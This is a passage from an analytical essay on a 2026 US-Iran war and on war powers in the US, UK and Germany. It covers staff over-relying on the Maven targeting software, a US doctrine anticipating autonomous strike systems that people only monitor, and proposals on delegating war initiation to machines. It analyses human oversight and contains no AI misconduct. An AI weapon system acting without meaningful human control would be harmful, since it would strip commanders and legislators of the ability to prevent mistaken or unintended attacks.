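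The officials who described the investigation blamed a combination of old intelligence, hurried planning and overreliance on Maven, which some Central Command staff expected to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed the Pentagon's cuts to the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, because of which no member of those teams reviewed the site. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company has since added a feature that re-checks intelligence and flags inconsistencies.

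If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because staff apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that somebody had checked. The mistake had been in the data for about ten years and did not come from the AI. The software failed to catch it, and staff who expected the software to do so had less reason to look themselves.

The evidence for this is still limited. The accounts in the Los Angeles Times, Zee News and Hindustan Times seem to rest on the same anonymous officials, and nobody outside the government can compare them with the investigation. Slower wars have also produced such errors without AI. In May 1999, more than six weeks into NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. This happened partly because the databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

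Hurry and reliance on AI are plausible contributing causes of the Minab strike, but nobody has shown that it would have been avoided without them. More time would at least have given people more chances to notice the school, and better software might have flagged it. Bloomberg reports that targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person for review.

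The number of targets also matters. If staff got 99.9 percent of targets right, they would still hit about one wrong target on a day with 1,000 targets, and about eleven among the 11,000 that Central Command had struck by 28 March.

### The April targeting doctrine

In April, during the investigation, the US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it and revealed the changes in June.

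The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as a person starting each action. It anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and a person monitors them, and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for AI to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't contain any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks.

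The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. It did not say which decisions count as critical. The statement is about current systems, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine's chapter, which is about future ones.

Having people monitor attacks instead of approving them reverses what happens when they fall behind. For example, an officer who needed five minutes to check each target could check 288 in 24 hours of nonstop work. If the software proposed 1,000 targets in that time and a person had to start each attack, the other 712 would wait. If the software started the attacks and the officer could only stop them, those 712 would go ahead unchecked.

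A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises, war games and other sources. The new text also has more on reducing civilian harm, though it is unclear whether any of it reflects lessons from Iran. The doctrine leaves in place the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons, but it shows that the military was planning for less human involvement before the Pentagon had published any findings on Minab.

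### Escalation

Trump also controlled the pace of most American escalation. In mid-March his forces bombed military sites on Kharg Island, which handles about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, but he spared the oil installations. Later that month he threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless, within 48 hours, it reopened the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Halfway through, he postponed the strikes for five days, whereas the 48-hour deadlines of 1914 and 2003 were not extended. Trump used his deadlines to bargain and could move them whenever he liked.

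Trump's control over one strike is less clear. On 18 March Israel bombed Iran's South Pars gas field, reportedly in coordination with the United States. Iran retaliated by attacking the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant, in Qatar. Trump denied having known about the Israeli strike. If he was telling the truth, an ally and some American officials had widened the war to energy supplies without asking him; otherwise, he had made the decision and did not want to take responsibility for it.

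Iran's political leaders lost much more control. Iranian units began firing missiles and drones within hours of the first strikes, under a decentralised strategy meant to let them fight without orders from the capital. On 7 March President Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for attacks on them and blamed miscommunication in the ranks. He said the attacks would stop unless American forces struck from those countries, but they continued. Pezeshkian had limited power over the military even before the war, because the supreme leader, not the president, commands Iran's armed forces. But the supreme leader, Khamenei, was dead, and Iran did not name his son Mojtaba as his successor until 8 March.

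The American and Israeli attack killed the man who could have ordered Iran's forces to hold back, and those forces had instructions that let them carry on without him. This is the clearest case in the war of political leaders losing control of a decision because operations moved so fast.

### Stopping the war

Trump had expected the war to last a few weeks, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. The main obstacle to ending the war has been disagreement, which leaders have had months to resolve.

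The first ceasefire is a partial exception. Pakistan put forward a plan on 5 April, Iran answered with ten points, and both sides accepted a two-week truce on 7 April, shortly before Trump's latest deadline for destroying Iranian infrastructure. Pakistan's prime minister said the truce included Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah, but Netanyahu and Trump said it didn't. Iran had also released several versions of its ten points, and the Persian and English texts differed. On 8 April Israel launched its heaviest attacks on Lebanon since the war began, killing at least 357 people, and Iran halted shipping through the strait again.

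Another day or two of drafting might have exposed this disagreement before the ceasefire started. It might also have prevented a ceasefire, because Israel could have refused any text that covered Lebanon. The vague text at least stopped most of the bombing of Iran.

After that, the negotiators had more time. American and Iranian delegations talked for 21 hours in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April without agreeing, and Trump imposed a naval blockade. The June memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum left 60 days to negotiate the rest. Within two weeks the two sides were exchanging attacks and had to agree to stop again, as RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official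 Says* reported. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked three merchant ships and American forces struck 80 targets.

Fast targeting did little to resolve the main dispute, which was over the strait. Iran could keep most ships away with mines, drones and occasional attacks, without winning a battle. In mid-November, after the strikes, commercial traffic was still about 65 percent below its prewar level.

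The surprise attack that opened the war made it harder to end. Pezeshkian complained on 4 December that Iran had been attacked three times during earlier negotiations, though he welcomed proposals for new talks. Tiền Phong reports that Iran's conditions include a guarantee against further attacks. The United States would find it hard to make such a guarantee credible, because it began this war while its negotiators were still talking to Iran.

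Rapid operations used up weapons faster than factories could replace them. CSIS estimated that the United States fired about 65 percent of its 2,330 Patriot interceptors between February and July. Trump reportedly called off a major attack because of the interceptor shortage. The speed of the early fighting thus limited what he could order later and may have made him more willing to wait.

Lindsay's argument that wars end when each side learns how much the other will endure fits these months fairly well. Iran has endured the blockade and a record fall in its currency without accepting American terms. The Pentagon put its military costs at $48.3 billion by November, and high fuel prices helped make the war unpopular with American voters. In October Trump promised not to resume strikes before the midterm elections on 3 November, but US forces carried out small strikes the day before the vote.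 His party then lost both chambers of Congress. A few days later he told CNN that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

By early December, leaders on both sides had plenty of time to deliberate but had not reached an agreement. Trump said around 1 December that he was no longer seeking a deal, according to Enikos' *Τραμπ* (2026). In The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), a Qatari official said that all parties were still in contact. A few days later, in remarks quoted in TASS's *US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war*, Trump said that American forces could go back in very soon, but "we can wait a little while". Despite the speed of operations, Trump could still decide to end American attacks at any time, but he needed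 Iran's consent to reopen the strait and settle the nuclear dispute.

A single incident could still restart heavy fighting. On 4 December an American F-16 crashed over the strait, and an uncrewed boat helped to rescue the pilot, according to Fakti.bg's *Тръмп чака Иран да предприеме стъпки за край на войната*. Trump said it was not yet clear whether Iran had hit the aircraft or it had malfunctioned. The boat may have given him more time to decide, because Iran's capture of the pilot would have created strong pressure to act. The effect of that extra time depends on how a leader uses it. In June a drone boat had also rescued the crew of a helicopter that went down near the strait. Trump blamed Iran, which said it had not deliberately targeted the helicopter, and American forces retaliated.

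## The US Congress and wars that move faster than a vote

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and pay for armed forces, and it makes the president commander in chief. Congress authorised neither the 2026 war against Iran nor the raid on Venezuela eight weeks earlier. Presidents started wars without a vote long before fast weapons existed, so the speed of weapons may not be the reason.

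### Repelling sudden attacks

The men who wrote the Constitution in 1787 also worried about speed. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought the House of Representatives would be too slow and wanted the Senate to decide alone. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed replacing "make" with "declare" so that the president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. According to *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026), only one delegate, Pierce Butler, argued for giving the president the power to start wars.

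Thomas Jefferson read the exception narrowly. In 1801 the American schooner Enterprise defeated a warship from Tripoli, then disabled it and let it go because Jefferson thought he could not go beyond defence without Congress's approval. In *War, Diplomacy, and Congressional Involvement* (2021), Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, still consider this the right boundary.

Harry Truman went much further. In 1948 a Justice Department memorandum had warned that sending troops to Palestine for any purpose beyond protecting American lives and property would go "considerably beyond existing precedents". Two years later North Korea invaded the South, and Truman ordered air and naval forces to fight before consulting congressional leaders. His advisers then considered asking Congress for a resolution. Scott Anderson recounts in *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*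 that friendly congressional leaders advised against it, partly because asking would weaken Truman's claim that he didn't need permission. The war lasted three years, so Congress had plenty of time to vote after the first few days.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on what they may lawfully do, has since developed a two-part test. A president may act alone if the operation serves an important national interest and its anticipated "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of war. The office uses "war" to mean long and substantial fighting that usually exposes American troops to significant danger.

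This test favours fast operations. A campaign that destroys 10,000 targets in a month does better on duration than one that destroys 1,000 in a year. The test also depends on what the president expects. Trump predicted that the Iran war would last four to five weeks, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*, but it was still going on in December.

Anderson thinks the test has been easy to pass because recent opponents were weak. It should be much harder to pass against China or Russia, since even a limited strike could lead to a very large war. He expects the government's lawyers to look for ways around it, such as defence treaties or a broader idea of self-defence, because a threat deters only if the other side believes the president has the authority to carry it out. He would prefer presidents to work with Congress, possibly by getting its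 authorisation in advance, which would also make the threat more believable.

### The War Powers Resolution

In 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto. It has four main rules for a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation:

- The president must report to Congress within 48 hours.
- The president must end the operation within 60 days of the date on which the report was due or arrived, whichever is earlier, unless Congress authorises it.
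- The president can take up to 30 more days if troops need them to withdraw safely.
- Congress can order the forces out at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

The last rule addressed the number of votes needed to stop a war, a problem that The Cipher Brief's *Operation Midnight and the President's War Powers* explains. If a president must ask Congress before fighting, a majority in either chamber can refuse. But if the president can start first, Congress has to pass a law to stop the war, and it needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. With everyone voting, 34 senators can then keep a war going even if the other 66 vote to end it.

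Ten years later the Supreme Court undermined this rule in an immigration case. A law allowed either chamber to overturn the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country, and the House had used it against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and giving the president a chance to veto it, and the president cannot veto a concurrent resolution.

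No court has applied *Chadha* to the War Powers Resolution. There is a decent argument that war is different, because Congress would be protecting a power the Constitution gave it rather than taking back one it had lent to an official. But administrations of both parties have called the concurrent resolution unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, and the president commands the troops. Congress responded to *Chadha* by giving joint resolutions a fast route to a Senate vote. Presidents can veto these, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen.

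### What counts as hostilities

The 60-day limit applies only when American forces are in "hostilities" or about to be, and the Resolution doesn't define the word.

Barack Obama reached the limit in May 2011, two months into the air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, and continued the campaign. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that there were no hostilities because the mission was limited, American troops faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using modest military force. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed with him.

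In September 2025 the Trump administration began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs. The 60 days ran out in early November, after the strikes had killed at least 60 people. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, reportedly told lawmakers that the limit did not apply. The administration said that drones carried out most of the strikes and that the ships launching them were too far away for the boats' crews to hurt anyone on board. Koh had relied on four conditions together, but the administration relied almost entirely on one, the lack of danger to Americans.

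On this reading, hostilities require an enemy who can fight back. Uncrewed forces could bomb people every day for a year without starting the 60-day clock, as long as those people could not fight back. Each improvement in the range of American drones would further reduce the role of Congress. The argument does not hold for stronger opponents. Iran could reach American bases, and 18 US service members had died by late July, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

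In *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, Jensen (2014) predicted that presidents would find the law did not cover drones, cyber tools and autonomous weapons. The law refers to "armed forces" entering hostilities, a phrase Congress wrote with soldiers on a battlefield in mind. He proposed extending it to the "supplies or capabilities" of the armed forces and to violations of another country's sovereignty.

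His amendment would clearly cover an autonomous drone over foreign soil. It might miss the boat strikes, because attacking an unflagged boat in international waters violates no country's sovereignty, and the lawyers could still deny that the strikes were hostilities. It would also cover many hacking operations, some of which are already reported to the armed services committees within 48 hours. The National Security Powers Act, which three senators introduced in 2021, had a better definition. It counted any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, including force used remotely. The boat strikes would have met that definition on the first day, but the bill never became law.

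### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces entered Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Five days later the Senate voted 52–47 to take up a resolution against further military action there, with five Republicans in favour. On 14 January Republican leaders argued that the fighting was over, so the resolution no longer qualified for the fast route to a vote. Two of the five changed sides, and Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to block the resolution. A one-night operation can therefore avoid the law by ending before the Senate votes.

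The Iran war lasted long enough to reach the 60-day limit. Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March, so the limit fell on 1 May. On 30 April Hegseth told senators that the ceasefire of early April "pauses or stops" the clock. The next day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026).

NewsGhana's *Trump Tells Congress Iran Hostilities Are Over, Sidestepping War Powers Deadline* (2026) reported that American warships were still blockading Iran's ports, which is an act of war, and had turned back 45 commercial vessels. More than 50,000 American service members were still in the region. Trump's claim that hostilities were over was strongest on the narrow point that nobody had exchanged fire since 7 April. It looked weaker after 7 July, when he resumed the strikes and sent Congress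 a new report. Wilkins (2026), in *‘Not How It Works’*, quotes critics who denied that this gave him another 60 days.

The dispute had little practical effect. If the ceasefire did not stop the clock, time ran out on 1 May. If it paused the clock after 36 days, the remaining 24 ran out on 31 July. If the July strikes started a new clock, that one ran out in early September. All three deadlines had passed by mid-September, when the two sides were still exchanging fire and Congress had not authorised the fighting.

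The 60-day limit also came after the heavy bombing of Iran, which took 39 days. At the early average of 380 targets a day, American forces could have hit 22,800 targets in 60 days. NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days, past the limit, but its pace was much slower. Congress chose the limit in 1973, shortly after a slow ground war, and a faster force can do far more in 60 days.

Democrats forced more than a dozen votes on the Iran war. Rand Paul was the only Republican senator to support them in the first, on 4 March (Pecorin, 2026, *Senate fails to advance Iran war powers resolution*). The House passed a concurrent resolution on 3 June (New York Statesman, *Trump faces jolt as US House passes resolution*), and the Senate followed on 23 June. DeCamp (2026) notes in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* that Congress had never used the 1973 law this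 way.

| Date (2026) | Chamber | Votes to limit the war | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47 | 53 |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 |
| 19 May (to advance a joint resolution) | Senate | 50 | 47 |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 |
| 16 June | Senate | 47 | 48 |
| 23 June (the House's June resolution) | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 |
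| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 |

Absences decided some of these votes. Five senators missed the 16 June vote, which failed by one. But full attendance would not have ended the war, because even the best results were 17 senators and 70 representatives short of two-thirds of each chamber's full membership.

The White House said the June resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). A day after it passed, Trump berated Republican senators at a closed lunch, and a separate joint resolution failed when several of them changed their votes. Two weeks later he resumed large-scale strikes. House Speaker Mike Johnson had argued that the resolution would weaken Trump in peace talks. It may have given Iran a reason to wait, but a threat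 backed by a vote of Congress would have been stronger than one backed by Trump alone.

When the Senate voted again after Republicans lost the midterm elections, the war's opponents lost support. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had backed them in September, said of the November resolution that "it's just a statement from Congress". He was right that Trump would ignore it, but Trump would almost certainly veto a binding joint resolution. A reluctant senator can therefore always object that a nonbinding resolution has no force and a joint resolution can't succeed.

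### Letting software start a war

None of these votes could have taken place during a missile's flight. Ashley Deeks considers such cases in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* and argues that a government that lets an autonomous system begin using force may in effect have delegated the decision to go to war. She discusses the paper in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*.

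Presidents have delegated decisions of this kind before. Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons. Deeks imagines presidents delegating to software instead, such as a system that launches nuclear weapons when it calculates that an attack is imminent, or one that responds to a cyberattack on a base by activating malware already planted in the attacker's equipment. She worries that such delegations weaken civilian command, produce actions the president did not intend and hide who made the decision. She wants Congress to write laws that ensure strong oversight.

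The exception for sudden attacks lets a president respond to a real attack, and presumably lets the president install a machine to do it. But if the machine misinterprets sensor data and strikes a country that had done nothing, the United States has started a war that neither Congress nor the president chose. Congress would have no time to vote before the strike, but if it had known about the system, it could have voted years earlier on whether to allow it and what it could hit.

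### Three reforms and three deadlines

Proposals to give Congress more control mostly fall into three groups. Three hypothetical cases help to compare them. In the first, missiles are ten minutes from an American aircraft carrier. In the second, a drone attack has killed American sailors, and the president wants to bomb the launch sites in ten hours. In the third, the president wants to begin an air campaign in ten days against a country that has not attacked.

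| Reform | Ten minutes | Ten hours | Ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic funding cut-off | No effect on the first response | No effect on the first strike, but limits a longer campaign | May deter a campaign that Congress won't fund |
| Advance authorisation with limits | Can settle beforehand what the response may include | Works if Congress foresaw the situation | Less needed, because Congress can vote on the actual plan |
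| Consultation group | Impossible | Possible by secure call | Easy, with time left for a vote |

At present, an unauthorised war can continue if Congress can't agree. The 2021 bill would instead cut off funding automatically after 20 days unless Congress voted to continue. If this rule had applied to the Iran war from Trump's report of 2 March, funding would have ended on 22 March, more than two weeks before the ceasefire. The weakness is that a president would have to sign such a law, or Congress would have to override a veto.

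Congress can get around the veto by attaching a restriction to money the president needs. It ended the American bombing of Cambodia this way in August 1973. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) describes a similar attempt by Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine, using the bill to keep the government open after 11 December. Their draft would bar spending on force against Iran until Congress authorises it, in return for billions of dollars to replace weapons. The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, said he would like to find a compromise, but the House appropriations chairman, Tom Cole, rejected any limit that Trump opposes.

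The plan would still let the president act in self-defence, as it must to pass the ten-minute test. But the administration already calls most of its operations against Iran defensive, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). The exception therefore needs a tight definition, such as one that lets forces stop an attack under way but not bomb a launch site the next day.

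Advance authorisation is the only one of the three that helps when a decision must be made in ten minutes. In January 1955 Congress authorised Eisenhower to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands against attack. The resolution limited where he could act but let the president decide when it expired. The law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was looser, with no expiry date or geographic limit. Obama later used it against Islamic State, which had split from al-Qaeda and did not exist under that name in 2001. A safer version would name the opponent and the permitted targets and lapse after a year or two, much like good pre-set guidance for an air force.

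In 2008, a commission led by former secretaries of state James Baker and Warren Christopher proposed that the president consult a group of about 20 congressional leaders before any fighting expected to last more than a week. Congress would have to vote within 30 days of the start of the fighting. The rule would usually not cover a single overnight bombing raid. It would have covered the Iran war, but Trump could have used an exception for secrecy to delay consultation until three days after the first strike. Consultation is still useful because congressional leaders may know something that the president's staff does not. But the leaders could not have stopped the attack, and Kaine and Young are right that consulting Congress does not replace getting its consent.

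### Would more time have brought a vote?

Congress can act quickly when its members agree. It declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, within about an hour of Roosevelt's speech requesting it. In 2001 both chambers authorised force three days after the September attacks. Both votes were fast enough for the ten-day campaign, and neither depended on modern communications.

Presidents have also had time to ask Congress for a vote and chosen not to. A senator questioned the Pentagon's top lawyer about Islamic State in May 2014. Obama began air strikes against the group in August and announced a long campaign in September, without seeking a vote first. Trump also had weeks before he attacked Iran. His reason for secrecy was to catch Iran's leaders together, and that no longer applied by the first evening of the attack.

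Congress has been absent from war decisions mainly because of the powers presidents have claimed since 1950 and because many members are unwilling to challenge them. Speed has played a smaller part, by letting presidents finish an operation before a vote. It would matter more in a sudden war with China or Russia, where the most important decisions might come in the first hours.

On 30 April 2026, the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the Iran war, and Thune said he did not plan a vote to authorise it. Members had known for two months that the legal deadline for Congress to approve the war was the next day. Congress then left Washington for a week, according to WTOP News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026).

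## The British and German parliaments

British MPs, unlike members of the US Congress, have no constitutional power to declare war. A prime minister may order an attack without asking the House of Commons, the elected chamber, and only has to keep its support afterwards. In Germany, the government normally can't send armed soldiers abroad where fighting is likely until the elected chamber, the Bundestag, has agreed. Both countries belong to NATO, so they often face the same crisis.

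### War by royal prerogative

In Britain the power to wage war formally belongs to the monarch. It is part of the royal prerogative, a set of Crown powers that need no act of Parliament. WiredGov's *‘Unconventional Practices’* describes how this power gradually passed to the cabinet, in which the prime minister has the last word. Parliament controls the money and the law that allows the armed forces to exist. But it has "no legal role" in authorising force, according to a Lords committee quoted in Full Fact's *Does parliament get a vote on military intervention?*

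Since 2003 a convention has softened this. A convention is a rule that courts don't enforce but politicians follow because breaking it would harm them politically. Tony Blair asked the Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq, and on 18 March 2003 it did, by 412 votes to 149. The invasion began two days later. About 45,000 British personnel were already in the region, so a vote against the invasion was a vote to withdraw troops who already faced the enemy.

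Later governments held votes on Libya in 2011, Iraq in 2014 and Syria in 2013 and 2015. *The War Powers Convention*, an interview with the political scientist James Strong, calls the convention "tentative" because a government could still dispute or abandon it. The briefing *Mind the Gap* points out that special forces deployments are exempt.

MPs have stopped an attack by vote only once. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. David Cameron recalled MPs from their summer holiday, and on 29 August they rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. He was the first prime minister to lose a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782, according to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war*. He could legally have bombed Syria anyway, but he accepted the result.

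Theresa May was in almost the same position in April 2018. A chemical attack hit the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April, and British aircraft joined American and French strikes a week later. MPs were on holiday again, due back two days after the strikes, and May did not recall them. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* reports that her government cited humanitarian grounds for acting without a vote, and that she made a statement afterwards but held no retrospective vote. She had taken only a day less than Cameron, so lack of time doesn't explain well why she didn't hold a vote first, and she knew that he had lost his.

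In January 2024 Rishi Sunak joined American strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea, without first holding a Commons debate or vote. Britain and its allies had publicly warned the Houthis on 3 January, the Commons returned from its Christmas break on the 8th, and the strikes came on the night of the 11th. A debate would have given the Houthis a better idea of when to expect an attack, but a vote on whether to attack needn't reveal the targets or the hour. In December 2015 British aircraft bombed Syria within hours of the Commons approving it.

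A Commons committee examined the convention in 2019 and wanted it recorded in a formal resolution, not a law. PoliticsHome reported that the committee feared legislating "for all possible contingencies" would bring court challenges to government decisions and legal action against soldiers. Where ministers had to act first, the committee wanted them to make a statement as soon as feasible, according to Army Technology's *Report says UK MPs suffer from a widespread lack of knowledge*. The Commons has not adopted such a resolution.

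### Defensive action against Iran

Keir Starmer made several decisions about the 2026 Iran war, and he had much more time to make some of them than others. He refused to join the American and Israeli attack of 28 February. That Saturday morning, he sent fighter jets to shoot down Iranian missiles and drones. On Sunday evening, he let the United States use British bases to destroy missiles in Iran before they could be launched. He explained these decisions to the Commons on Monday afternoon in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (Starmer, 2026).

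When MPs asked for a vote, Starmer replied that "there is no convention for a vote in relation to defensive action". He said there could be no such convention because defensive action has to happen at very short notice (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 2nd March 2026*, 2026).

This is a good argument for the jets, since Iranian drones were already in the air. It is weaker for the bases, because the Commons met less than a day after he gave permission and can sit at a weekend, as it did on a Saturday in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falklands. Still, every hour of waiting might have let Iran fire more missiles at places where British people were staying.

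It hardly applies to what followed. On 20 March, three weeks into the war, the government extended its permission for US use of British bases to cover missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz (House of Commons Library, *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*). Three days later, the Liberal Democrats' spokesman was still demanding a vote (Liberal Democrats, *Starmer permission for US use of British bases must have Parliamentary vote*, 2026). When asked whether the government would seek approval before letting foreign forces attack from British bases, a defence minister said it considered permissions case by case (Parallel Parliament, *Military Operations*, 2026).

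Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July, twelve days after the United States resumed large-scale strikes. Labour had changed its leader, which does not require a general election, as OPB's *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) explains. Burnham reportedly backed a decision that Starmer and senior ministers had made the previous Friday to keep the bases open for defensive strikes. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Approves Continued US Use of British Bases for Some Defensive Strikes* noted that his office had not confirmed this.

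The limit did have some effect, since ministers had refused to let B-2 bombers fly offensive missions from Diego Garcia, a base in the Indian Ocean, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Approves US Use of UK Bases for Iran Strikes*. But the prime minister decides which missions are defensive, and so whether the convention applies. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether the distinction can survive in a real war. Destroying a missile launcher to protect Qatar also stops Iran from using it against an American offensive. Starmer promised to monitor what aircraft did from British bases. To do that, officials would have to know the aircraft's targets in a campaign that was hitting hundreds a day.

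Two private members' bills in the UK Parliament were meant to close the gap. The *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* would require Parliament's approval for foreign forces to use British bases in armed conflict, and ministers would have to withdraw permission if Parliament refused. In some circumstances, approval could come afterwards. The *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* would require ministers to publish their aims and a legal assessment before asking the Commons for consent. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

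### The Lords and AI weapons

The convention on deploying forces gives MPs no say over what those forces' weapons may do autonomously. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the Commons, published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons, according to the UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

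The government's answers came two months later, in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

| The committee asked for | The government replied |
|---|---|
| An official definition of fully and partially autonomous weapons | No, because campaigners would use it as the starting point for a treaty banning them |
| Human control at every stage, especially in choosing and attacking targets | Yes, but the type and timing of human involvement should depend on the context |
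| Proof that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning, with a set threshold for a new review | A new review is appropriate after a material change; no threshold given |
| An effort to ban AI from nuclear command and communications | Human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI" |
| Enough time and information for Parliament to examine AI policy | Agreed in principle, with secret matters shared through "appropriate mechanisms" |

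The American directive uses its definition of autonomous weapons to determine which weapons three senior officials must approve. A British minister can't copy that rule while the government refuses to define autonomous weapons, because the rule has to say which weapons it covers. The government could have written a definition for internal use and stated that it implied no ban, even if its worry about a treaty is sincere.

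As an example of how context matters, the ministry thought that a high-speed air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. That is sensible for civilians on the ground, but an air-defence crew can also start an international crisis. The committee had specifically asked the government not to use autonomous weapons in ways that risked unintended escalation. In its reply, the ministry promised research and talks with experts and allies.

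The Lords debated the report in April 2024, as Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) records. That November the ministry issued the internal rules on dependable AI that it had promised. The government's defence review of June 2025 announced a "digital targeting web", due in 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion, to connect sensors to weapons so that forces can find and hit targets faster. The government therefore wants faster targeting with people still involved, and leaves the ministry to decide how they are involved. Parliament can ask questions, but the ministry does not need its approval for any weapon.

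### Germany's parliamentary army

The German parliament's control over military deployments began with a court ruling. In 1993 German crews were flying on NATO radar aircraft that monitored a no-fly zone over Bosnia, and German soldiers were joining a UN mission in Somalia. Both the opposition Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, sued. On 12 July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that such missions were lawful within organisations like NATO and the UN, but that the Bundestag had to consent, normally beforehand. The judges derived this requirement from the constitution's provisions on the armed forces and from German tradition since 1918, as it is not written in any article of the constitution. They described the armed forces as a parliamentary army.

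The court left the procedure to legislators. According to Langenfeld's *Das neue Gesetz über die parlamentarische Beteiligung*, they used that freedom to pass the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005. The act has nine short sections (Bundestag, 2005). It covers any use of armed German forces abroad in which soldiers take part in armed operations or can expect to.

In the ordinary procedure, the government applies to the Bundestag in good time before the mission starts. The application must state the task, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject it by simple majority but can't amend it.

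Small missions have a simplified approval procedure. The government explains why the mission is of low intensity and importance, and every member receives the request. It is approved automatically after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members (32 of the Bundestag's current 630) demand a debate. The act's examples include an armed reconnaissance party and individual soldiers on exchange with an allied army. The procedure cannot be used for participation in a war.

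If danger is imminent and the mission can't wait, the government may act first. It must inform the Bundestag and apply for consent without delay, and if the Bundestag refuses, the mission must end. The same exception covers rescues when a public debate would endanger the people to be rescued. The Bundestag can also revoke its consent. Unlike Congress, it would not need a two-thirds majority to override a veto, though members of the governing parties would have to turn against their own chancellor.

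The act does not change the separate rules for an attack on Germany itself. The Bundestag declares a "state of defence" by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the chamber that represents the states. If an attack begins and nobody can make that decision in time, the declaration counts under the constitution as made when the attack started.

The British committee thought that no law could deal with every contingency. The German act, which does not try to list contingencies, lets the government start a mission before parliament votes. The mission can continue only if parliament then approves it.

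### An unarmed radar plane and a desert airfield

Two court cases tested when the German government needs parliament's consent to deploy forces. In early 2003, as an American invasion of Iraq approached, German crew members flew on NATO radar aircraft over Turkey. The government called this routine alliance surveillance and did not ask for consent. The Free Democrats, by then in opposition, sued again.

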